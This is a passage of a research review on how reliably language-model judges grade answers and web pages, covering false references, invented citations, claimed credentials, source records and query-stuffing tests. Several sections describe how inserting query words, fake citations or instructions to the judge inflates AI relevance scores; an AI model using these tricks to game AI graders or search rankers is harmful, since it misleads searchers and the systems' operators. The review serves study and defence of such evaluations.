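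Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of wrong references by editing good ones to reach a false conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the analysts (κ) was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with the false ones. With a reference taken from an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50, no worse than with no reference.

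Judges do not always follow a reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers and swapped each reference answer for a wrong one. In one question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They told the judge to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted "Joyce John II" and rejected "Buffon".

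On science questions with implausible false references, GPT-4o's accuracy by this standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. With plausible false references, it fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the implausible ones. Letting a model reason first also helped it follow the reference. Qwen 3 30B fell to 49.3% without reasoning and 85.2% with it.

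Differences in the judges' confidence probably explain why these results seem to contradict those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed false references too readily. Lee and colleagues used well-known facts and often absurd replacements, and the problem almost vanished when the false reference matched the judge's own answer. Krumdick and colleagues hid their errors in worked solutions to hard problems. A judge like GPT-4o therefore tends to accept a reference it can't check, even though it tends to overrule references on questions it can answer without help.

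Ignoring the reference is useful when the reference is wrong, but harmful when the facts have changed since the model's training. GPT-5 avoids the second problem because it mostly follows the reference as instructed, but this means its grades are only as good as the reference.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. A question may have several right answers, or a page may give a true answer that is less specific than the expected one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges using only references mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all make the same error.

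### Evidence instead of a reference

Ordinary web pages don't come with a verified answer, but a judge can split the page into claims and search other sources for evidence on each one. It then has to decide whether the evidence is good and what to conclude from it. A later section discusses how well models recognise trustworthy sources.

An answer can agree with the retrieved text and still be wrong. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, and it received the same passages the chatbot had retrieved. Its agreement with human raters (κ) was 0.40 on whether the passages supported the answer, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It also gave higher scores for correctness than the humans did, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with their 1.24.

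Incomplete evidence causes a different error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked four judges whether documents cited in a text were still in force or had been replaced. With the publisher's complete record of replacements, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations on the affected documents than they had from the texts alone, with no record.

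This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. The judges apparently took the missing entry as proof that the document was current. When warned that the record was incomplete or unverified, three of the four judges returned most of the way to their earlier performance, including their earlier false alarms. A search that finds nothing could mislead a judge in the same way.

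Judges can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked judges to rule on claims that had evidence on both sides. They could return a verdict that favoured neither side, but often picked one. In the cases where judges picked a side after being told to list the evidence for and against, most of them had usually listed the evidence against their verdict. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 such cases and 13 of 37.

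### Comparisons with specialists

The largest comparison is in medicine. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply met a particular criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698 for agreement with the physicians, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 for the physicians' agreement with each other.

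*JHealthBench-L* (2026) found the reverse on a small subset of the same data. Over 52 cases, its model graders had agreement scores of 0.667 to 0.674 with physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians. Models therefore seem to be roughly as good as an individual physician at this task, though not clearly better. But the models were applying criteria that physicians had already set for a good reply, so the results do not show that a model could find a medical error on a web page without such criteria.

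Using an expert's criteria can bring a model's grades much closer to those of experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model judge's scores for financial work correlated with expert grades at only 0.20 when it used a general prompt written by someone without financial expertise. With a detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.63.

In law, specialists often disagree too much to provide a firm standard for checking a model's judgments. *BenGER* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on solutions to German legal cases. The judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers', but the reviewers' scores for the same solution typically differed by 24 points. The judge's scores for the correctness of the legal result had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' scores when people wrote the solutions and 0.62 when models did. Perhaps models write wrong solutions as fluently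 as right ones, which would make their errors harder to spot.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point because of this omission, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all gave it 5.5 or 6, close to the examiners' average. GPT-5.4 Pro identified the missing provision but treated it as a minor fault, and none of the models penalized the omission as heavily as the strictest examiner did.

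The evidence is clearer when a legal question has an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a model grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against the official answers. The model agreed with human raters on 88% of them. It rejected a correct answer in 10.8% of all cases, often because that answer was less specific than the official one, and accepted a wrong answer in only 0.9%. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88). With the official answers and the relevant laws to consult, they could grade reliably without specialist legal training.

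## Can a model recognise expertise and trustworthy sources?

Correct detail, awareness of exceptions and first-hand evidence are signs of expertise that a reader can find in the text itself. For example, many gardening websites tell people to pinch out the side shoots of tomato plants. Someone who copied this advice might add nothing to it, but an experienced grower would add that bush varieties are an exception, because much of their fruit grows on the side shoots. The grower might also describe a plant that became overgrown one summer and include a photo.

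A model judge can check the exception about bush varieties against what it learned in training, but it can't check whether the writer has ever grown a tomato, because a language model can easily invent the story of the unruly plant. Other evidence is outside the text, such as who the author is, the site's past accuracy, and whether a study it cites exists.

Google's guidelines for its quality raters, who assess its search results, cover both kinds of evidence. Raters consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google (2022) added "experience", which means first-hand knowledge of the subject. The tomato grower has plenty of it, while a botanist who has never gardened may have more expertise. Authoritativeness is roughly the site's reputation as a place to go for that subject. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google considers trust the most important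 of the four. The other three contribute to trust, but a page doesn't need to show all three (SEO Insights, *Google E-E-A-T and the Quality Rater Guidelines*, 2026).

Google gives the example of a medical institution's health site with content from doctors. A rater with a web browser can look up the institution and the doctors, but the models that Alaofi and colleagues prompted for a trust score could not.

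GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all accepted more passages as relevant when the prompt asked for a trust score. GPT-4o called 41% of passages relevant, up from 32% with the basic prompt, and human assessors agreed with 63% of those labels, down from 69%. This may be because the final grade combined relevance and trust, so a passage could gain marks for sounding trustworthy without answering the question. But the prompt also differed from the basic one in other ways, and a similar request raised agreement with human assessors in Microsoft's tests. Neither study checked the trust scores themselves.

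### What sways a model on contested questions

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which features of a web page make a model more likely to adopt its answer when sources disagree. They collected yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and paragraphs from real web pages on both sides. They gave each model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and asked it to answer using only those two. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

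The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured how their win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Win rates rose substantially when they added a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question. They also rose when the researchers added related keywords or a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious. Signs of credibility (scientific references, a more objective tone, technical language, and a fake author's name and phone number) either made little difference or lowered the win rate.

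Wan and colleagues regard this as a failing, because people give weight to references and a neutral tone. But the added references were poor evidence, because the researchers had asked a model to add them without giving it any sources. It probably invented many of them, and a careful reader would have been right to ignore them. Some of the rewriting also weakened the argument. One original passage said that landline phones are secure, while the "objective" version said only that they may be more secure than mobile phones. The models' preference for relevance is harder to defend, since a sentence repeating the question adds no evidence.

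The researchers also asked the models to rate each source's credibility from 1 to 5. These ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. A model's credibility ratings may therefore be a poor predictor of what sways it when it writes an answer. The study used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and showed them no web addresses or publication dates.

### Invented references

Fake references had a much larger effect in a recent test of model judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge choose between a correct and a wrong answer to each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another model had added invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer but not to the correct one.

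The paper doesn't report how well the judges did before these additions. A second test on questions from the same benchmark gives a rough idea. There, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one sounded hesitant, but neither relied on citations. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | Wrong answer has invented citations | Invented citations, but judge is warned | Wrong answer only sounds certain |
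|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 93% |

All three judges could evidently recognise most of the true answers, so the citations probably caused most of the errors in the first column. Gemma did no better than chance.

The warning to watch for this kind of false authority helped all three models, but the test may overstate the benefit. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The same rule would reject good pages on the web, which often cite their sources.

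Asking the judges to review their own verdicts helped less than the warning did. Of Claude's 106 errors, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In its reviews, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested citations on both true and false claims. They gave seven models one claim at a time, with a real citation, an invented one or none. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year. The researchers expected invented citations to make false claims more convincing. This happened slightly in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, but in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, invented citations reduced the error rate on false claims.

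Invented citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 18% to 37%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 47%. The paper attributes this to "authority pressure", but a citation supporting a true claim gives a model no reason to reject the claim. Suspicion seems a better explanation for Claude, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama, because the citations made them more likely to reject both true and false claims.

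Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models weren't simply detecting fakes. But many of the real citations had nothing to do with the claim. Half of all the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the real ones attached to general-knowledge claims all came from science, medicine or law. Objecting to such a citation would be reasonable, but Qwen 3 8B, the small model that graded the responses, may have counted some objections as errors.

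Citing an invented article from a leading journal had about the same effect as citing one from an obscure journal. These models apparently responded to the presence of a citation, largely regardless of the publication's prestige.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Yin and colleagues' judges chose between a plain answer and one with elaborate support, while Khurana and colleagues' models saw one claim with a bare citation. Ranking often involves the first kind of judgment, because a ranking system compares pages that answer the same question.

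### Credentials and endorsements

A writer can also borrow authority by naming an expert. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions, stating that a certain kind of person thought the answer was, say, B. For medical questions, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The researchers tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

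An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell to 52% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and to 19% when a physician did. It rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer. Models designed to reason before answering were no more resistant than the others. However, the researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities without letting it write out any reasoning, so the test may have removed these models' main advantage.

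The paper calls this pattern a bias, but it makes sense to trust a physician more than a first-year student. If p is the share of endorsements that are right, the model's accuracy with a physician's endorsement is:

accuracy = 92% × p + 19% × (1 − p)

Deferring to the physician raises the model's accuracy above the 54% it gets alone, as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. If the physician is right 90% of the time, the model gets about 85% of the questions right. Deference lowers accuracy when the endorsements are mostly wrong, which is easy to arrange on the web because anyone can type "board-certified physician". A later section describes invented experts on live websites.

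*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites research showing that people, too, find someone with an academic title more credible, and that hearing a statement twice makes it seem more accurate to them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that readers have always been uneven judges of web sources. A model that takes a credential at face value is therefore no more gullible than many of its users. But a person can look a physician up in a medical register, and a confirmed credential is real evidence. A model that receives only the passage can't do this check, however capable it is.

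Expert-sounding prose may sway a model even when the writer claims no credential. Mammen and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity as it read correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, with neither person named. They then subtracted the difference between the two patterns from the model's activity while it answered questions with misleading endorsements, and the experts' endorsements misled it less. This suggests that expert-sounding prose and an expert's title affect the model in partly the same way. That makes it harder to tell whether a judge that rewards an expert's page is responding to the expert's knowledge or writing style.

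### Real reputations in the wrong field

A true credential can be irrelevant to the question at hand, as a heart surgeon's title is little evidence that they know about tomatoes. People make this distinction at least some of the time. Schuster and colleagues recount a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although people usually find newspapers more credible than individuals.

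Models can take into account whether a source has expertise in the topic at hand. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content but different source labels, and asked them to choose the better one. The models chose the version labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the articles were research papers about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision.

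One exception was *PNAS*, a prestigious general science journal, which ranked highly in every field. That is defensible because it publishes in many of them. But for papers on computational linguistics, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above WMT, a conference devoted to machine translation. The models may have known too little about WMT. The paper also reports that telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

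These preferences depend on the model recognising the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the organisation's name, but in only 53% when it saw its X handle. More worryingly, models tended to treat different names for a source alike if the names looked similar, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this with a lookalike name.

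Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented source to remove the influence of real reputations. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable default when nothing else is known, though a popular account can easily be wrong.

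When the researchers included the social media account's table twice, all 13 models switched from preferring the government agency's version to preferring the account's, although the second copy added no new information. When two different accounts supported the same facts in a single table, the models still favoured the agency, so repeated text influenced them more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the agency. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

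### Giving the model a source's record

A source's record is better evidence of reliability than its name. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with a history in which one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two sources' histories, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the models' choices shifted.

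The paper doesn't define a correct choice, but simple arithmetic suggests one. Suppose there are two possible answers, the sources disagree, and nothing else favours either side. Then either the first source is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. Taking the records at face value, the probability that the first is right is:

(7/8 × 4/8) / (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 7/8

A model should therefore side with the better record every time, and swapping the records should shift its choices by 100 percentage points. Nearly all the larger models could say which source had the better record, but few of them fully used it:

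| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Asking a judge whether it can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one is therefore a poor test of whether it will prefer the reliable one.

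The records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether reports were independent had a large effect. When two people reported the same thing, its choices shifted by 75 points depending on whether they had relied on separate observations or on the same one. Qwen 3.5 27B's choices shifted by 59 points in the same test, but by only 2 when one person repeated a report. These models resisted repetition far better than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested, but their task was easier. The prompt described where each report came from, and web pages that copy one another seldom include that information.

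Restating the relevant facts about each source can help a model. When the researchers did this before Qwen 3.5 27B made its choice, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26. It rose to 64 when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the effect rose from 5 points to 14 and then 65. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B hardly changed how it used the records, even with the rule.

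A search system can also account for a source's reputation itself instead of leaving that to the model. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a reliability weight for its type of source. For instance, a forum post with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 would score 0.40, below a hospital's page with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9, which would score 0.54. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72.

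The collection was small, and its metadata already showed which sources were weak. On the open web, someone would first have to identify the weak sources among millions of sites, and a site that successfully posed as a hospital would be given as much weight as a real one. A service can avoid this problem by searching only sources that people have approved, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* notes that it then can't answer every question.

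## Can query words alone make a text look relevant?

Copying the reader's query into a page takes almost no effort, unlike inventing a physician or a journal article. Copying the query was enough to raise a page's score on 1990s search engines, and it still works if a model judge treats the query's words as evidence that a text answers the query.

Alaofi and colleagues read through cases where their nine models disagreed with TREC's assessors. Many of the false positives contained the query's words but nothing useful, so the researchers measured what share of the query's words each passage contained. The average was 69% for passages that GPT-4 and the assessors both rejected, 74% for passages that both called relevant, and 80% for GPT-4's false positives. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

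The count doesn't prove that the words caused the errors. Passages that share more words with the query are usually closer to its topic, which makes them harder to reject for other reasons too. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 and human assessors had rejected. The model wrongly accepted about 70% of them, but its estimated probability of relevance rose only slightly with word overlap (the rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.28 for two sets of queries). The paper presents this as contrary to the earlier finding. However, search systems had already selected these articles, so most of them probably matched the query well, and comparing only good matches will understate the effect of word overlap.

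GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted only 17% to 22% of the same articles, but they rejected many more of the relevant ones than Llama did. Measuring the effect of the query words alone requires adding them without changing the rest of the text.

### The insertion tests

Alaofi and colleagues tested this with nonsense and with real passages. They made the nonsense by drawing 100 random words from the Brown corpus, a collection of 1960s American English, for each of 53 TREC queries. A search system had returned each real passage for its query, but both the human assessor and the model under test had judged it not relevant. They picked 50 of these passages for each of the 27 combinations of model and prompt.

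They then added the query to each text once. In some versions they inserted it whole at a random position, and in others they inserted each word separately, including words like "the" and "of". With the query "safe internal temperature for chicken", the nonsense might read "harbour eleven safe internal temperature for chicken merely oath" in the whole version and "chicken harbour for eleven safe merely temperature oath internal" in the scattered one.

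Finally, the model graded the text from 0 to 3. The researchers counted only 0 as correct, because the text was unrelated to the query before the change and the query's own words tell a reader nothing new.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 14 of the 53 passages (26%) that were made of random words but contained the whole query. A 3 means that a passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. With so few passages, the true rate could be about 12 points higher or lower. GPT-4 made this error less often when the query's words were scattered, and also with the two longer prompts, one of which required it to explain its label.

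The researchers also tried nonsense passages of 200 and 400 words, again with one copy of the query. GPT-4 made more errors as the text got longer, even though the query made up a smaller share of it, so the model wasn't simply responding to word frequency. The other models showed no consistent pattern.

Real passages misled GPT-4 more often than nonsense did, but with the basic prompt it usually gave them a 1. The paper's main measure, the average distance from 0, makes it hard to tell frequent small errors from rarer large ones. If one judge gives a 3 to 26 of 100 texts, another gives a 1 to 78 of them, and both give the rest a 0, then both have an average error of 0.78. But on TREC's yes-or-no version of the scale, where only 2 and 3 count as relevant, the first judge has 26 false positives and the second has none.

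Measured by average error, most of the nine models were susceptible to some degree, and the real passages generally caused more error than the nonsense. GPT-4o resisted well, particularly on nonsense.

Some of the 1s are defensible, because a passage that a search system returned for a query is often near the topic, and a 1 only requires that it seem related. The paper also doesn't say whether all the real passages started at 0. If some already had a 1, then a 1 after the insertion isn't an error that the insertion caused.

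Across the 27 combinations, those with a higher κ tended to make smaller errors on stuffed texts. The correlation was −0.68, so differences in κ account for about 46% of the variation in these errors. The basic prompt did well on κ but left models much more vulnerable to stuffing than the other prompts did. This makes sense because κ is measured on ordinary passages, where a judge that relies on query words will look competent as long as those words usually accompany an answer.

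Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier research, that matching words also influence human assessors. An assessor in a hurry might give a 1 to a sensible passage containing the query, though nobody would give a 3 to random words. None of the insertion studies had people judge the altered texts, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models'.

### Wording against meaning

An inserted query supplies matching words, but it also looks like a heading, and a heading normally announces what a text is about. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of words from the effect of meaning. They took passages that both the assessors and the model had called not relevant and put one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

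- An answer without the query's words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions."
- The query's words without an answer: a remark that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping.
- The bare query: "do goldfish grow."

The judges were the four small open models from the paper's tests of overrating, using the UMBRELA prompt. When the passage began with the answer, most models mainly gave it a 1 or a 2, and 3s were rare. When it began with the words alone, Gemma 3 4B gave about the same labels as for the answer, while Qwen 3 8B mostly gave 0s. When it began with the bare query, Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Qwen and Mistral 7B were fairly robust.

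Yu and colleagues conclude from the scarcity of 3s that models systematically fail to recognise an answer when the query's words are missing, but the rating scale doesn't support this. An answer followed by a passage about something else is close to the definition of a 2, which covers answers "hidden amongst extraneous information". A 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query, so it would be too high a rating here.

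The 1s are also debatable, though they look more like real misses, since a 1 means that the passage doesn't answer the query. Cyprinids are the carp family, which includes koi, and many koi are orange, so a careful reader could not be sure that the sentence was about goldfish. The researchers avoided the query's words so strictly that they made the answer vaguer, and the test can't show whether a model gave a low score because the familiar words were absent or because the sentence was obscure.

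Gemma's grades for the bare query are much harder to justify. It gave a higher grade to a passage that repeated the question than to one that answered it, which is wrong on any reading of the scale. The word-grouping sentence also contains "goldfish" and "grow", so the words alone can't explain why the bare query scored so much higher. Gemma must have responded to the complete phrase or to its resemblance to a heading. GPT-4's results with nonsense support this, since the whole query misled it more than the scattered words did.

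### Why another study found GPT-4o almost immune

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, used the same basic prompt as Alaofi and colleagues and got a very different result. They inserted queries from TREC 2019 and 2020 into real passages picked at random from a collection of millions, and into scrambled words from the same collection. They added the query, or only its main words, one to three times at the start, middle or end.

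Inserting query words almost never made GPT-4o rate a text as relevant. Each setting had about 485 texts. When the whole query was inserted, GPT-4o gave a 2 or a 3 to one text in one setting and to none in the others. When only the query's main words were inserted, it gave those scores to at most 1% of the texts in any setting, or about five texts.

Tamber and Lin ran the same test on retrievers and rerankers. Here an altered text succeeded if it reached the top five, out of the whole collection for a retriever and out of 100 candidates for a reranker. For the judges, success meant a 2 or a 3. With the query at the start of the text, the success rates were:

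| Model | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Scrambled words, query once | Scrambled words, query three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (retriever) | 1.4% | 34.0% | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 25.6% | 57.1% | 44.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because reaching the top five is a different measure from earning a 2, but the effect of repetition is still clear. Repeating the query helped a text greatly with the retriever and the reranker, much as it did with the search engines of the 1990s, but didn't help with the judges. Scrambled words also did better with the retriever and reranker than real passages on other subjects. Tamber and Lin suggest, though they aren't sure, that the inserted query has more influence when the text has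 no coherent subject of its own.

A page stuffed with query words could therefore get past the early stages of a search system that uses models like these, even if a judge such as GPT-4o would give it a 0. Larger models of the same kind did not reliably prevent this. MonoT5-large ranked scrambled words that included the query in its top five more often than the smaller MonoT5-base did.

Llama 3.1 8B accepted 22% of scrambled texts when the query's main words came at the end, compared with about 1% when they came at the start. The words may have had more influence at the end because they came just before the instruction to grade, but that doesn't explain why the whole query in the same position worked on only 5% of the texts.

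Tamber and Lin describe the judges' vulnerability to inserted queries as generally low or negligible, whereas Alaofi and colleagues say that models are highly influenced by them. These conclusions differ mostly because the studies tested different things. The 26% figure is for GPT-4, and both studies found that the newer GPT-4o resisted queries inserted into nonsense text. The prompt can't explain the difference between the two models, because its wording was the same, although it clearly mattered for GPT-4 itself.

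Tamber and Lin's passages were also easier to judge, because a random passage from a collection of millions is almost certainly unrelated to the query. They didn't insert queries into passages that a search had returned and an assessor had rejected, which were generally the hardest in the earlier tests. They also counted only 2s and 3s as successes, so their results would not show any 1s that GPT-4o gave.

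### Partial answers and claims

People who stuff real pages with query words usually start with text that is already related to the subject, and GPT-4o was far easier to influence with such text than with nonsense. When Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, it raised 46% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6% below a 2. The same change moved passages from fifth place to first in 55% of cases with BGE-large and 71% with MonoT5-large.

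Suppose a passage advises cooking chicken until it is "well above 70 °C, and hot all the way through". A 2 seems fair, because that is only part of an answer. Placing "safe internal temperature for chicken" above it doesn't make the figure more exact. A heading can help a reader see what a passage is for, so perhaps a few of the grade increases were deserved, but a 3 still requires the exact answer. The study's most useful result for a page's owner is probably that adding query words can often raise a mediocre text to the top grade, even though it doesn't help a worthless one.

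The kind of query matters too. Most TREC queries are questions or topics, but some collections use claims that a searcher wants to check. Tamber and Lin tested Llama 3.1 8B on two of these: SciFact, which has expert-written scientific claims, and Climate-FEVER, which has internet claims about climate change. With the claim inserted once, the model gave a 2 or a 3 to 25% of random passages on SciFact and 16% on Climate-FEVER. With scrambled words, the rates were 40% and 35%. On the TREC queries, the rates in the same test were about 2% or less. The researchers didn't run it on GPT-4o, to save money.

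These higher rates are partly a problem with the test. Copying a question into a text doesn't answer it, but if someone searches for "vitamin C prevents colds", a passage containing that sentence does take a position, so 0 may not be the only right label. The passage still lacks the evidence that a person checking the claim would need. A writer could exploit this by copying popular claims onto a page without supporting them.

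### Queries in other languages

If a judge only matched words, a query translated into Vietnamese should do little for an English passage. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tried this with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They inserted the query as a phrase, in English or one of seven other languages, into passages from TREC 2022. These are some of the false positive rates from their main results:

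| Language of the inserted query | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No query inserted | 22% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 38% |
| Irish | 25% | 31% |
| Swahili | 26% | 30% |
| Russian | 30% | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 36% |

The query increased false positives in all eight languages, and for GPT-OSS, Russian and Vietnamese increased them more than English did. Apart from names and numbers, which may stay the same in translation, a Russian query shares no words or even an alphabet with an English passage. The models must have responded to the phrase's meaning and treated its presence as a sign of relevance. A defence that looks for the query's exact words would miss a translated query.

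The size of the effect is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about the false positive rates for unaltered passages. Its text gives 19% and 23% instead of 22% and 26%, without explaining the difference. The English phrase therefore added either 5 or 8 percentage points for GPT-OSS and either 12 or 15 for Qwen. Either way, most of the false positives occurred even without the phrase.

The choice of passages is again the most likely reason that Qwen3-32B showed an increase while Yu and colleagues found the smaller Qwen 3 8B fairly robust to the bare query. Yu and colleagues used only passages that both the model and the human assessor had already rejected. A general TREC collection includes many borderline passages, for which a small effect is enough to raise the score from 1 to 2. The same reasoning explains why Vo and colleagues found a larger effect than Tamber and Lin did with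 random text.

Vo and colleagues also inserted instructions to the judge. In English, these raised the false positive rate much more than the query did, to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen. Alaofi and colleagues had found that the query had the stronger effect, but they compared it with a milder sentence that gave no order. Language mattered more for instructions than for queries. With a Swahili instruction, GPT-OSS's false positive rate was 18%, lower than with no insertion. Inserted queries are harder to filter out than instructions because they can pass for ordinary text.

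### Newer models

No one seems to have published an insertion test on a leading model of 2026. Such models would very probably give random words containing the query a 0, since GPT-4o nearly always did so in 2024. It is much less clear whether adding the query to a partial answer would still raise its score from 2 to 3.

The closest evidence comes from unaltered passages. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 with TREC's assessors, using a measure similar to κ that gives partial credit for near misses. They also tested BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a text's words match a query, by converting its rankings into grades:

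| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the query's words (BM25) | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Word matching did little better than chance because search systems had already selected these passages, so even the irrelevant ones tended to contain the query's words. Sonnet was clearly doing much more than matching words.

Sonnet could still misjudge a passage that matched the query's words by coincidence. One query was "what is the name of a baby nurse", which presumably meant the job title. A passage about first names mentioned that Fatima means "baby's nurse". The assessor gave the passage a 0, but Sonnet gave it a 2. The passage does contain a name and a baby's nurse, so Sonnet may have taken an ambiguous question too literally. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini,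 2026) found that four models from 2024 disagreed with assessors most persistently on particular kinds of query, including ambiguous ones and requests for definitions. A writer trying to exploit word matches might have the most success with queries like these.

In another case, a mistyped query about the politician London Breed was paired with a passage about a dog trainer called London. Sonnet and the assessor both gave the passage a 0, while a small classifier trained on a few human labels gave it a 2. Agichtein and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate large errors, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen. Sonnet's grade differed from the assessor's by two or more steps on at most 7.7% of the TREC 2022 passages, a figure that includes disagreements from any cause.

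Sonnet also recognised an answer that avoided the usual term. The query was "what is cold bridging", and the passage described anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge for heat and cold. It never used the phrase "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", but Sonnet gave it a 2, as the assessor did. The passage contains "cold" and "bridge" separately, so it is a weaker test than the goldfish sentence, though its English is much clearer.

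The paper's own method shows that searching for words can work well when the words are well chosen. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short programs for each query, which graded every passage without a language model. For "when was the salvation army founded", one program looked for the organisation's name and a sentence about its founding that included 1865 or 1878. On the 2019 to 2021 collections, the programs' grades matched the assessors' about as closely as Sonnet's did.

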